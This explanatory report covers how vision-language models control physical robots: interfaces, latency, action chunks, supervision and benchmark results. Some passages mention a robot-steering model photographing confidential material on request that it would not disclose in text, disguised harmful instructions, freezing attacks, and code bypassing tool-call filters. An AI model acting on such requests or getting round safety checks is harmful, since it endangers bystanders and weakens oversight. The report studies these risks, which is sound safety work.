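# Safety of vision-language models controlling physical robots

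## What does it mean for a vision-language model to control a robot?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers first used VLMs to caption photographs and answer questions about them, but robotics laboratories now also use them to control bench-mounted arms, four-legged robots and humanoids. The model's output may be a plan or a call to other software that moves the robot, so a mistake in it can damage objects or injure people. Making these robots safe is partly a problem about AI models and partly a much older problem about machinery, and the two fields have different vocabularies and very different standards of proof.

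### From a sentence to a motor current

Someone says "Please clear the table" to a kitchen robot with two arms, a camera and a wheeled base. The table holds two plates, a bread knife and a mug half full of hot coffee. The request doesn't specify which objects to move, in what order, or where to put them. A conventional industrial robot, which repeats a programmed path, could not act on it.

Software passes the sentence to a VLM together with the camera image. The VLM returns a list of steps: carry the mug to the sink, stack the plates, put the knife in the rack. It then calls other software to carry out each step and uses new images to check whether the step worked. A VLM in this role is an orchestrating model. In Google DeepMind's robots, the orchestrating model gives a second model a plain-language instruction for each step, and the second model produces the movement (Parada, 2025, *Gemini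 Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*).

That second model is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement commands. Developers often build one from an ordinary VLM. According to the Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, they reassign the VLM's least-used tokens to represent movements (tokens are the word fragments from which it builds text). People then perform many tasks with a remote-controlled robot, and the developers train the model to reproduce the recorded movements from the recorded images and instructions.

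A VLA is one kind of policy, a learned rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write a VLA policy as a probability distribution, π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l), where aₜ is the action at time t, o≤ₜ is everything the robot has observed up to then, and l is the instruction. Training usually adjusts the model to make the demonstrators' actions as probable as possible. This objective has no term for harm. If no child reached across the table during the demonstrations, the training data contain no example of how to respond when one does.

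An action is a set of numbers. The size of the set depends on the robot's degrees of freedom, which are the independent ways it can move. An elbow has one degree of freedom, and placing a hand anywhere in space at any angle takes six. The five-fingered hand that Google DeepMind fitted to the humanoid Apollo 2 has 22 on its own, as Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*.

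From a single observation, many VLAs predict an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out before querying the model again. Chunks make motion smoother and reduce computation, but the later movements in each chunk are based on an old image. Suppose a chunk lasts half a second and a hand enters the scene just after the camera captures the frame. The arm will finish the chunk without responding to the hand unless another part of the system interrupts it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, treat this as a separate design problem because a robot that acts while it computes needs a rule for when new observations should replace an earlier sequence.

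The last component is the low-level controller, a fast loop in software or hardware that drives the joints and, on legged robots, keeps balance. It compares each joint's actual position with its commanded position and sets the motor current to reduce the difference, often hundreds of times a second. It has no representation of mugs or people. The current produces torque, the arm lifts the mug, and the camera sends a new image back to the top of the chain.

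Faults can enter at any of these layers and look the same from outside. Gao and colleagues describe a robot that is told to find a cup, wash it and put it down, but closes its gripper on nothing. The estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been wrong for that cup, or the movement may have come too late. An orchestrating model cannot identify the fault from an empty gripper alone, and repeating the instruction fixes only some of these faults. The orchestrating model's checks can also reduce performance. Anthropic found that a VLA supervised by a language model did somewhat worse overall than the same VLA alone, even though newer language models are better at recognising when a VLA's proposed action will fail. The strongest supervisors did help on tasks that the VLA could not do by itself.

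### Hazard, risk and the safe state

"Hazard" and "risk" have stricter meanings in machine safety than in everyday usage. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a knife, hot coffee, or the robot's moving arm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A knife is the same hazard in a rack as in a moving gripper, but the risk is much higher in the gripper.

A safety function is a function of a machine whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, such as stopping a robot arm when somebody steps into its work area. Recognising which plates are dirty is not a safety function, because a mistake only wastes time. Engineers call a safety function safety-rated if it was designed and assessed to a functional safety standard, with a stated limit on how often it may fail dangerously. For industrial robots, that limit is commonly around one dangerous failure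 in a million hours of operation.

Developers of learned models instead usually report the share of attempts that succeeded. The two figures are hard to compare because most failed attempts hurt nobody, and an attempt can succeed while the arm passes a few centimetres from someone's face. Parada writes that Gemini Robotics ER 2, the orchestrating model released in July 2026, can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. This is useful, but a good benchmark score does not make the ability safety-rated.

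A robot's safe state is a condition in which it no longer endangers anyone. Cutting the power usually puts a bench-mounted arm with joint brakes into this state. But a humanoid without power falls over, possibly onto someone, and a gripper that needs power to stay closed will drop a pan of hot oil. Whether cutting the power is safe therefore depends on the robot, and sometimes on the moment in the task.

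### Why refusing is not enough

Developers usually safeguard a chatbot by training it to refuse harmful requests, and they often add a filter that blocks bad output before anyone reads it. Robot developers have used the same approach with some success. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test of hundreds of harmful robot instructions disguised as normal ones. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reported that the company's Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. It is less clear how reliably a model trained to refuse in conversation will refuse when it controls a robot. The Physical AI Safety Institute cites an experiment by Sharrock and colleagues in which Anthropic's model Claude, steering a robot, photographed confidential material on request and handed it over, though it would have declined to disclose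 it in text.

But the request to clear the kitchen table is reasonable, and the model is right to accept it. The danger appears later, when the robot is already moving, and depends on how the arm moves and who walks into the room.

From that point, some of the usual methods of software safety become less reliable. A program can run first in a sandbox, and an operator can often undo its effects, but nobody can undo a scald. The essay *open questions in physical ai safety* argues that with a physical body, sandboxes, dry runs and rollbacks provide estimates rather than guarantees. Li and colleagues add that a safeguard may achieve nothing if it reaches the correct decision too late, and that milliseconds count in some situations. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model is off by 0.96 seconds on average when it identifies the moment something happens in a video, such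 as when a cup is full enough to stop pouring. That may be accurate enough for pouring coffee, but a robot hand moving at half a metre per second covers 48 centimetres in that time.

Unlike a chatbot's refusal, a robot's inaction can have direct physical consequences. If a robot freezes halfway through pouring, the liquid keeps flowing. The Physical AI Safety Institute classes freezing as an inconvenient failure, much less serious than hitting a person. That seems right for a wheeled robot with empty hands, but it is wrong for a robot holding a hot pan above a toddler or one in mid-stride on a staircase. Li and colleagues include "freezing attacks" among the ways to attack a VLA.

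Sources disagree somewhat about which safety problem is neglected. *open questions in physical ai safety* says that keeping a robot from bumping into people is a solved problem that has little to do with the model, and that the unguarded part is the model's decisions. The Physical AI Safety Institute still lists collisions with people among the possible failures of current systems, though it expects commercial pressure to deal with them. The problem can fairly be called solved for a robot arm behind a fence, but that claim is much harder to defend for a humanoid in a kitchen, where contact with people and objects is part of the job and the model chooses the path.

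### How the field got here, and where the robots work

In the first systems, the language model did not control the motors directly. In SayCan (2022), a language model ranked a fixed list of skills the robot already had, and the system corrected the ranking by estimating whether each skill would work from the robot's current position. Code as Policies and VoxPoser soon went further by having language models write robot programs or maps of where to move. Li and colleagues place the turning point at RT-2 (2023), whose developers treated robot actions as tokens and trained one model on both web data and robot demonstrations. More vision-language-action models (VLAs) followed, including the openly released OpenVLA and the π₀ series, which generates continuous movements for fast, dexterous work. In 2025 and 2026, developers brought back an orchestrating model to direct the VLA, as in Gemini Robotics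 1.5 and 2, because a VLA alone tends to lose track of long tasks. The newest general models can also control robots without a VLA. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra steered simulated robots directly, with no training on the tasks, and succeeded in 22.48% of attempts on average across 42 tasks, compared with 19.34% for the best trained robot policy tested.

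Robots do fewer tasks commercially than in demonstrations. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) found that, as of February 2026, autonomous robots were in regular service for delivery, inspection and warehouse picking, mostly as purpose-built systems doing simple tasks. Robots did most other factory and household work only in the laboratory. Tidying and laundry folding were closest to being ready for homes, while robots were still unreliable at parts of kitchen cleaning.

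Google DeepMind announced the best-known factory trial of a layered system on 10 November 2026, in Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Apollo 2 humanoids worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, picking loose metal brackets out of bins and placing them in containers in the order the line needed them. The orchestrating model followed the workflow, and the VLA moved the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time. According to 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026), the head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said that a few weeks of additional training had improved the model markedly and that performance fell only slightly on the real line.

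The trial was a proof of concept, and 凤凰网科技 noted that Google DeepMind had not disclosed how many attempts were made, how long they took or how fast the line ran. For comparison, Rivière and Denain put the reliability of established warehouse picking above 99%. The VLA in the trial did less well on some jobs closer to clearing a table. It moved a hanging cup to a table in 75% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). None of these percentages measures how often a failure put a person at risk.

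### Preventing, limiting and restoring

Each safeguard for such a robot prevents harm, limits it, or restores the task afterwards. Suppose the kitchen robot is swinging the mug towards the sink when a child runs up to the table. A sensor that halts the arm before it reaches the child prevents the injury, as does an orchestrating model that detected the child earlier and postponed the step. If the arm does hit the child, a cap on its force may limit the harm to a bruise instead of a fracture. To restore the task afterwards, the robot may plan the step again, or a person may operate it remotely to pick up the pieces of the mug, but neither reduces the child's injury.

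Which job a safeguard can do depends on time as much as on design. It prevents an injury only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to reach a safe state < time until the injury.

Suppose the hand holding the mug is 25 centimetres from the child and moving at half a metre per second, so it will reach the child in half a second. A protective circuit that detects the child and stops the arm within 0.2 seconds prevents the collision. A VLM that needs a second to interpret the image is too slow, however good its judgement, and so is a remote operator who needs five seconds to take control. If instead a cloth has slid against a hot stove and will catch fire in a minute, the VLM and the remote operator both have time to prevent the fire, but the circuit can't prevent it because it detects only people.

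## How is the model connected to the robot's motors?

A VLM produces text, while a motor needs an electric current that changes many times a second. Developers can connect the two at several levels. They may have the model specify the force at every joint, or have it write only an instruction such as "carry the mug to the sink" and leave the movement to other software. The model's interface to the robot consists of the commands it can send and the information it gets back. This interface determines how often the model has to produce a command and which of its mistakes the software between it and the motors can catch.

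### Five kinds of command

The least abstract command is a joint torque, the turning force a motor applies. The model reads the robot's sensors and returns one number per joint, which means 12 numbers for the Go2, a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree, and 29 for Unitree's humanoid, the G1. The model has to send new numbers almost immediately, because a torque that steadies a leg now may tip the robot over a moment later. The motor electronics can cap the current or shut down when a motor gets too hot, but they have no data about the room, so they apply a torque that swings an arm at someone's head as they would any other.

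If the model sends target angles instead, the low-level controller calculates the torques, but the model must still work out which shoulder, elbow and wrist angles will bring the hand to the mug. Developers can leave that calculation to other software by letting the model move the gripper step by step. A gripper command usually has seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the fingers. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) compared these choices on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 9.72% when it set joint angles, 15.56% when it set gripper positions and 18.06% when its commands gave a direction and a distance.

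The layer below can reject a gripper command if the arm can't reach the target, or halt the arm during the movement. On real robots in the same study, contact beyond the controller's limits triggered protective stops, in which a machine's own safeguards halt it. One happened when a gripper touched the table while folding a thin cloth. These stops usually ended the attempt because GPT-6 Astra could not recover from them.

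A gripper interface can also be very limited. A sample in Google's developer documentation has only two commands. One moves the gripper to a point either at table level or high above the table, and the other opens or closes the fingers. The model cannot specify a speed or a force.

Models are good programmers, so a developer can also ask the model for a controller instead of a movement. The model writes a program that reads the sensors and sets the motors, and the program then runs at full speed without the model. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes *Agent as Policy* by Jia and colleagues, which works partly in this way. The model inspects the scene, writes programs, issues commands and adapts to what happens. With this approach, the motors don't have to wait for the model, and a person or another program can read the code before it runs. But a bug also takes effect at full speed,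 and the model may see the result only afterwards. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Anthropic's study of language models on robots, Berman, Ilie and colleagues also had models train new policies by trial and error. These policies are neural networks, which a reviewer can't read as they would a program.

A skill is a behaviour programmed or trained in advance, with a few parameters that the model sets. For a walking robot, the parameters may be a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate, which a trained policy converts into leg movements. For an arm, the parameter may be the name of an object to pick up. One command to pick something up can cover many seconds of movement, so the model needs to send far fewer commands than if it specified each movement.

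Skills can also return a reason when they fail. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (Galanti, Shah and Dao, 2026) introduces an orchestrator called Pigey, whose skills report four kinds of failure: no workable grasp, no workable path, a target out of reach, or too many steps. The model can request only objects that a separate detector has found and labelled. If a skill reports a successful grasp but the gripper's sensor shows empty fingers, the software records a failure. These checks catch many mistakes about what is possible, but none tests whether an action is dangerous, so a request to pick up a bread knife within easy reach would pass them all.

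The most abstract interface passes a sentence to a VLA. The VLA produces some movement for any instruction, so it can refuse almost nothing. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the company's smaller VLA outputs only numerical robot actions, so it cannot reply that a request is unsafe. Galanti and colleagues found that π₀.₅, a widely used VLA, made almost the same movement whether they asked for the vegetarian item, the dangerous item or everything except the cup. A model with this weakness can't be relied on to notice that an instruction is harmful.

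An orchestrating model can also review the VLA's movements before the robot makes them. In the GPT-6 Astra study, software converted π₀.₅'s proposals into gripper movements, which Astra then accepted, changed or rejected. The success rate was 25.83% when Astra reviewed four movements at a time, compared with 5.83% when it only gave the VLA instructions. Reviewing each movement separately used almost three times as many tokens and did slightly worse. Anthropic found that supervision made a VLA somewhat worse, but that VLA was already good at most of its tasks. On RoboDojo, π₀.₅ alone succeeded only 6.91% of the time, so Astra had many more errors to correct.

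### Gemini Robotics 2: a VLA as one tool among several

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, combines skills with a VLA. Its orchestrating model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is a version of the general model Gemini 3.5 Flash with extra training in reasoning about physical scenes. The model outputs only text, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). The robot's developer has to write the software that turns this text into action.

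Google's *Robotics with streaming* describes how to connect a model to a robot. The developer first declares the robot's abilities as tools, each with a name, a short description and a list of parameters. A tool can be a vision-language-action model (VLA), a navigation function or a speech program. A tool called "navigate", for instance, takes the name of a place. The developer then opens a connection to the model that stays open for the whole task, and sends images, sound and text through it. When the model selects a tool, it sends back the tool's name and parameters. The developer's software runs the tool on the robot and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step.

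To clear the kitchen table, ER 2 might first call the navigation tool with "table", then send the VLA the sentence "carry the mug to the sink". The VLA breaks the sentence down further. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) explains that the previous generation's VLA divided an instruction such as packing a rain jacket into movements of a few seconds each, beginning with taking the jacket out of the wardrobe. The orchestrating model doesn't specify these movements. It can work the same way when a person moves the robot, and Google tested ER 2 with a remote operator in place of the VLA.

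ER 2 follows the work through a stream of at most one image a second. An image alone does not prompt the model to respond, so Google recommends a "heartbeat", a small program that sends the latest image about once a second with a written request to inspect the scene. The model then replies that the step is going well, issues the next instruction, or reports that the whole task is complete. Its estimates of progress are rough. When Google asked ER 2 to sort video frames into five bands, from just started to nearly finished, it chose the right band 57.4% of the time. If the model decides too early that a step is finished, it may tell the VLA to let go of a mug that is not yet over the counter.

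Google requires developers to mark physical actions as "blocking", so the model waits for one action to finish before it chooses another. This prevents it from ordering two conflicting movements. It also makes interruption harder, so Google advises developers to keep the heartbeat running during a movement. But in Google's sample program, the function that carries out an action shares a thread with the heartbeat. If a developer puts a ten-second movement in that function and changes nothing else, the heartbeat stops and the model gets no new image until the movement ends.

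### HomeBody: skills without a VLA

Robotics researchers often call the orchestrating model System 2, the VLA System 1 and the low-level controller System 0. In September 2026, Huh, Gu and colleagues at Stanford and Caltech asked whether System 1 is still necessary now that general VLMs have improved so much. *HomeBody* connects GPT Astra directly to a library of skills on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot can navigate, pick up and put down objects, open a drawer and take something out of it.

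Each skill accepts a precise target. For picking, the model selects an object in the camera image, and for placing, it selects a point in three-dimensional space. The drawer skill lines the hand up with the handle, hooks the handle and walks the robot backwards. Skills correct small errors themselves and report the outcome to the model, which can then change its plan.

The model also needs information about things the robot's camera can't currently see. Before its first task, the robot explores the kitchen with cameras and a laser scanner, and Astra uses the recordings to build a simulated copy of the room. In one demonstration, a person said they had forgotten their medicine. The system used stored images to find the right drawer, walked the robot there, took out the medicine and handed it over.

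A VLA in Gemini Robotics 2 will attempt any instruction, including one that nobody has tested. HomeBody can only combine the skills in its library, so engineers can test each skill separately and give it suitable limits. They could, for example, cap how hard the robot pulls a drawer and make it check for people behind it before it steps back. But a robot without a wiping skill can't wipe the table. The simulated room can also go out of date. It won't show a child who came in after the exploration, so the walking skill or a separate sensor has to detect the child.

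### VoLo: interrupting an action and holding still

*VoLo* (Chen, Hadfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator designed to handle interruption. Its tools are asynchronous, so the model can keep monitoring the scene after a call starts the robot moving. The VLA, again π₀.₅, sends 15 commands a second to a bench-mounted arm. Every five seconds, a VLM looks at the latest camera image and decides whether to continue, move on to the next step or start a recovery. Besides the image, it reads only a short record of the current step and recent decisions, which keeps the check quick.

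If the model chooses recovery, the software first holds the arm still so that the robot's own movement doesn't make the scene worse while the model is processing. The model then uses a longer record of the task to choose a response. It can resume the movement if the alarm was false, make a new plan, reword the VLA's instruction, or use a separate grasping or placing skill.

Holding still is easy for an arm on a bench. Chen and colleagues note that other robots may need a special policy to keep them safe while they wait. A humanoid, for example, has to keep balancing even when standing still. Holding still also helps only after the model has noticed a problem. With one check every five seconds, the VLA sends 75 commands between checks, and the VLM needs additional time to interpret each image. The developers found this rate reasonable for the speed of their arm, but they plan to make checks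 more frequent in future versions.

### How far a robot moves between decisions

Berman and colleagues estimate that a model would need to send about 83 commands a second to balance a legged robot in real time. In their tests, large models without extended reasoning produced one response every 2.5 to 5 seconds, in which time the legs need roughly 200 to 400 commands. The researchers had to pause their simulator whenever a model was computing, and a real robot would have fallen over. Humanoids and quadrupeds therefore need a separate low-level controller for balance.

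The delay still matters when another controller keeps the robot upright. Suppose the model sets only the walking speed, and the robot walks at half a metre per second. It covers

0.5 m/s × 2.5 s = 1.25 m

between two decisions at the faster rate, and 2.5 metres at the slower one. If somebody steps into its path just after the camera has taken a picture, the model first completes a decision based on the old picture and then needs another 2.5 to 5 seconds for the new one. The robot may therefore walk between 2.5 and 5 metres before it responds.

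This calculation assumes that the robot keeps walking at the last speed it received. A controller with a time limit would stop it sooner, and a command to walk to a particular spot ends when the robot gets there. The type of command therefore affects what the robot does before the next command arrives.

| What happens at each interval | Interval | Distance covered at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Balance command for a legged robot | 12 ms | 6 mm |
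| VLA command in VoLo | 67 ms | 3.3 cm |
| New image for Gemini Robotics ER 2 | at least 1 s | at least 50 cm |
| Response from a large model without extended reasoning | 2.5–5 s | 1.25–2.5 m |
| VLM check in VoLo | 5 s | 2.5 m |

More capable models are not necessarily faster. When GPT-6 Astra controlled a real G1 through the robot's existing controllers, it spent about 90% of each run deliberating, and a single manipulation trial took over an hour. In a simulated kitchen where time kept passing while the model deliberated, it correctly decided to turn off the burner under a pan once the egg in it had set. One decision took eight seconds. The burner was off about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg had charred.

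### Action chunks: moving without a fresh look

A VLA is much faster than a large general model, but it still needs time to process an image. Action chunks give the robot movements to carry out in the meantime. The low-level controller keeps the arm on its planned path during a chunk, so if a mug moves during that time, the arm can still move accurately towards the mug's old position.

*CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth et al., 2026) used 1.6-second chunks on a Unitree G1 controlled by Gemini Robotics On-Device. Each chunk contained target angles for the arms and hands, walking velocities, and a direction for the body to face. A separate whole-body controller converted these into commands for every joint and kept the robot balanced. The VLA planned again only after the robot had carried out the whole chunk. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 80 centimetres during one chunk, and the robot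 cannot respond to a new image until the chunk has ended and the VLA has processed the image.

Other systems discard the end of each chunk. The robot policy in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) predicts 50 commands at a time for simulated household tasks, and the robot carries out at most 32. The system then takes a new image and predicts new commands to replace the rest. The later commands in a chunk depend on a guess about what the earlier ones will achieve, so if a cup slips slightly during the first few movements, all the movements after that can fail. A monitor can also pause a chunk partway through when something looks abnormal, and the system then takes a new image before it continues.

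Chunk length also matters when a general model plans the movements itself. In the RoboDojo tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 15.56% when it planned one gripper movement at a time and 11.39% when it always planned four. It scored highest, at 20%, when it could choose any number from one to four, and it used less than half as many tokens as with single movements. It could plan further ahead during simple movements and look more often during difficult ones.

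### In the cloud or on the robot

Developers can run the model in a data centre or on a computer inside the robot. Using a data centre lets a small robot use a model far too large for its own computer. ER 2 runs in Google's data centres, and developers reach it over the internet. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that the robot maker Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models in a similar way, to work out what needs doing and keep track of multi-step plans.

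The robot has to send an image and wait for the server to process it and reply. With Google's permanent connection, the robot doesn't have to start a new request each time, but the delay still varies with the network and the number of other users. At half a metre per second, each extra 0.1 seconds of delay adds five centimetres to the distance the robot travels before it responds. If the connection fails, no answer arrives, so the robot needs a fallback that works without the cloud.

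Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 runs on the robot itself. This removes the network delay and the need for a network connection, though the computation still takes time. Google DeepMind warns that the model is weaker at unfamiliar tasks and at controlling robots with many degrees of freedom. The company evaluated it mainly on standing two-armed robots, so the results provide little evidence of how safely it would control a walking one.

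Many robots can combine the two, with a large model in the cloud choosing a step every few seconds or minutes and a smaller VLA on the robot carrying it out. A short network delay then does not have to interrupt the movement. But this is also a safety risk, because the arm may keep carrying the hot mug while the large model, which was supposed to watch for problems, receives no images.

### What the interface allows and where a check can go

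An interface limits harm by leaving out dangerous commands. A model that can only name a place to walk to can't make a humanoid run, and one that can only open or close a gripper can't choose how hard it squeezes. These limits hold even if the model misunderstands the scene or follows a malicious instruction. But the remaining commands can still be combined in harmful ways. For example, a robot that can only pick up and place objects gently can still put a bread knife on the floor beside a toddler.

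Developers can catch this kind of mistake between the orchestrating model and its tools. Commands there are still readable sentences, such as "put the knife on the floor", and are usually infrequent enough for another model or a person to review. But the reviewer approves each step before the robot moves, and can't know whether someone will enter the room partway through.

Further down, between the VLA and the low-level controller, the command is a set of numbers. A motion filter can check these numbers against limits on speed, position and force many times a second, and it can react to a person a sensor has just detected. But it can't determine from the joint angles whether the gripper is holding a knife or a spoon. Google DeepMind recommends protection at both levels for On-Device 2: an orchestrating model to assess the meaning of a task, low-level controllers to avoid collisions and control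 force and balance, and safety functions built for the particular robot.

The orchestrating model cannot replace those safety functions. ER 2 can stop a robot when a person comes close, but Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. The independent stop must therefore work even when ER 2 sends the wrong command or none.

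The position of the check matters especially if the model can write code. A program with access to the motor interface could bypass a filter that inspects only tool calls, perhaps simply because the model found a more direct way to complete the task. The check is effective only if it sits below the lowest-level command the model can send.

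## How well do these systems work, and how do they fail?

How much protection a robot needs below the model depends on how often the model fails, and in what way. In 2025, Sharrock and colleagues at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, published *Butter-Bench*, which had language models steer a robot vacuum cleaner through the steps of fetching butter for someone. The robot had no arm, so the models didn't have to pick anything up. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had most trouble planning movements in several stages and understanding what the people around them wanted.

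By November 2026, a general-purpose model could tie a knot with two real robot arms. Progress has been so fast that results from the summer may already understate what the newest models can do, but the older studies describe failures in more detail.

### Anthropic's tests on arms and legs

Berman and colleagues tested twelve language models in a study Anthropic published in July 2026. The tests used a simulated arm, quadruped and humanoid, a real Unitree Go2 quadruped, and toy problems such as balancing a pendulum. Depending on the test, a model chose every motor command, wrote a control program, trained a new policy, or directed an existing one.

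The researchers tested control of the arm with LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. Each model got 200 attempts, choosing the gripper's movements based on images of the scene and readings from the gripper's force sensors. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%. Claude Mythos Preview had the highest rate, with 11 successful attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview but finished fewer tasks, because it made more mistakes and corrections.

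Much of the models' difficulty was in locating objects. Giving them depth maps and labelled outlines of the objects made almost no difference. A much simpler tool did help. The model could move a small red cross around the gripper camera's image to find out which object was under the cross and how far away it was. With the cross, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

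The researchers paused the simulator between commands for the legged robots but not for the arm. The results for the legged robots therefore show what the models could do if they answered instantly, while the arm results include the effect of the models' response time.

Even with the pause, no model got the humanoid up from the floor. The quadruped was easier, and several models wrote programs that kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, long enough for the researchers to consider the balance stable. But when the starting positions included lying on its back, Opus 4.6 never got the quadruped to stand.

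The models did better when they only had to set the quadruped's speed and direction while a trained policy moved its legs. Across eleven navigation tasks, Mythos Preview had the best overall score, 54 out of 100. The models could handle simple searches, but they usually failed when they had to remember a route or keep track of where the robot was. On a course with invisible walls, which the robot could find only by failing to get past them, Opus 4.7 scored 3%. Its predecessor had scored 15%, so a newer model is not always better at a given task. All the models did better when they were given the robot's heading in degrees.

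More reasoning usually didn't help, and it made responses much slower. With one or two images and no extended reasoning, most responses took 5 to 15 seconds. With a high reasoning setting, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds, and sometimes as long as three minutes.

### When supervision makes a robot worse

Berman and colleagues also had the language models review the movements proposed by MolmoAct, a VLA. A model could accept each proposal, change it, or substitute its own.

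Every language model completed far more of the LIBERO tasks by supervising MolmoAct, accepting or overriding its proposals, than by moving the arm itself. But every pair did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview, the strongest model, did worse as a supervisor than the older Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it too often overrode proposals that would have worked.

The researchers then designed three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overrode it much more often on these than on the familiar tasks, and completed some attempts. Only Mythos Preview completed a significant share. The oldest Claude models accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often as before, so their approval did not indicate whether a movement would work. Each model had only 36 attempts at the new tasks, too few to rank the models precisely.

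A little algebra shows why the same supervisor can help in one place and do damage in another. Suppose the VLA alone succeeds in a share *s* of attempts. The supervisor spoils a share *f* of the attempts that would have succeeded and rescues a share *r* of those that would have failed. Together they succeed in

s(1 − f) + (1 − s)r

of attempts. This is an improvement only if (1 − s)r is greater than sf. For a VLA that succeeds 95% of the time, the supervisor's rescue rate has to be more than 19 times its spoiling rate. For a VLA that always fails, any rescue is a gain. π₀.₅ came close to that in the RoboDojo tests, where GPT-6 Astra's reviews helped.

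This formula counts completed tasks, while a safety supervisor is supposed to prevent injuries, and the two goals can conflict. A developer who sees supervision lower the success rate has a good reason to make the supervisor intervene less, but it may then also stop fewer dangerous movements. The harm from a mistaken intervention depends on what the supervisor is allowed to do. If it can only stop a bench-mounted arm, a false alarm usually delays the task by a few seconds. The models in Anthropic's tests could substitute their own movements, and a supervisor with that power can steer an arm off a safe path and into something.

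### The bin and the glass door

Two of the tests on the real Go2 went wrong in ways that the simulations could not have shown so clearly. In one, Opus 4.6 was steering the robot around an office. The researchers had drawn a green crosshair at the centre of its camera image, which had already helped the model notice that it was walking down a corridor at a slight angle. The model later recognised a small rubbish bin ahead, but said it was out of the way because it was to the left of the crosshair. The bin was directly in front of the robot, which walked into it, caught a leg, and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot.

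In the other test, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had to find an overturned table marked with a large blue X, about 7.5 metres away. The robot started with its back to the table, facing a glass door. The model mistook the table's reflection in the glass for the table, and the robot charged at the door. Berman and colleagues write that the robot "was stopped" before it damaged the door or itself, but they don't say who or what stopped it.

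These anecdotes come from a few informal runs, so we can't use them to estimate how often a robot would do this. But they do show that there was little to prevent the mistake from causing a collision. The model had a camera and recognised the right object each time, and its command to walk forward was ordinary. The walking policy received only a speed and a direction, so it had no basis for rejecting the command and would have carried it out even if a crawling child had been in the bin's place.

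The researchers also asked several models to complete one loop of the office corridors using the camera alone, and none succeeded, whatever help they had. Some went past the turning, while others turned too early or too far and went back the way they had come.

### Results since September 2026

All the models in Anthropic's study are now out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee soon connected it to a cheap robot arm and gave it paintbrushes. The employee asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the fifth version was remarkably good.

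Results on real robots have also improved. The robotics company XDOF runs a test called Ember-0, in which two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, tasks that earlier models had failed in all 143 valid attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests into one index, in which general language models now rank first and second. On the five benchmarks that Playground has followed longest, the best policy now completes 43% of tasks at least four times out of five, up from 25% three months earlier.

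A humanoid is harder to control than a pair of arms because it also has to walk. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1 with ten tasks from homes and light industry. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every scored episode of playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But no model reliably loaded the dishwasher. In 90 episodes across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

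Artificial Analysis's 61% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's result from July, when no model could get the same type of humanoid off the floor, because the two studies measured different abilities. In Anthropic's test, the model had to make the robot stand up, either by commanding its motors or by producing a controller that did. Artificial Analysis ran the models inside software for coding agents, which lets a model write and run its own programs. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep its notes and code for the scored ones. The firm describes this as "directly controlling" the humanoid, but Anthropic uses "direct control" more narrowly, to mean that the model chooses each low-level command separately.

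Every model in the newer test walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. That would be a very large improvement if the models' own programs kept the robot balanced, but a much smaller one if a trained walking policy did. The 61% result is good evidence that a model can do useful work with a humanoid when it can practise and write code, but weak evidence that it can keep the robot balanced.

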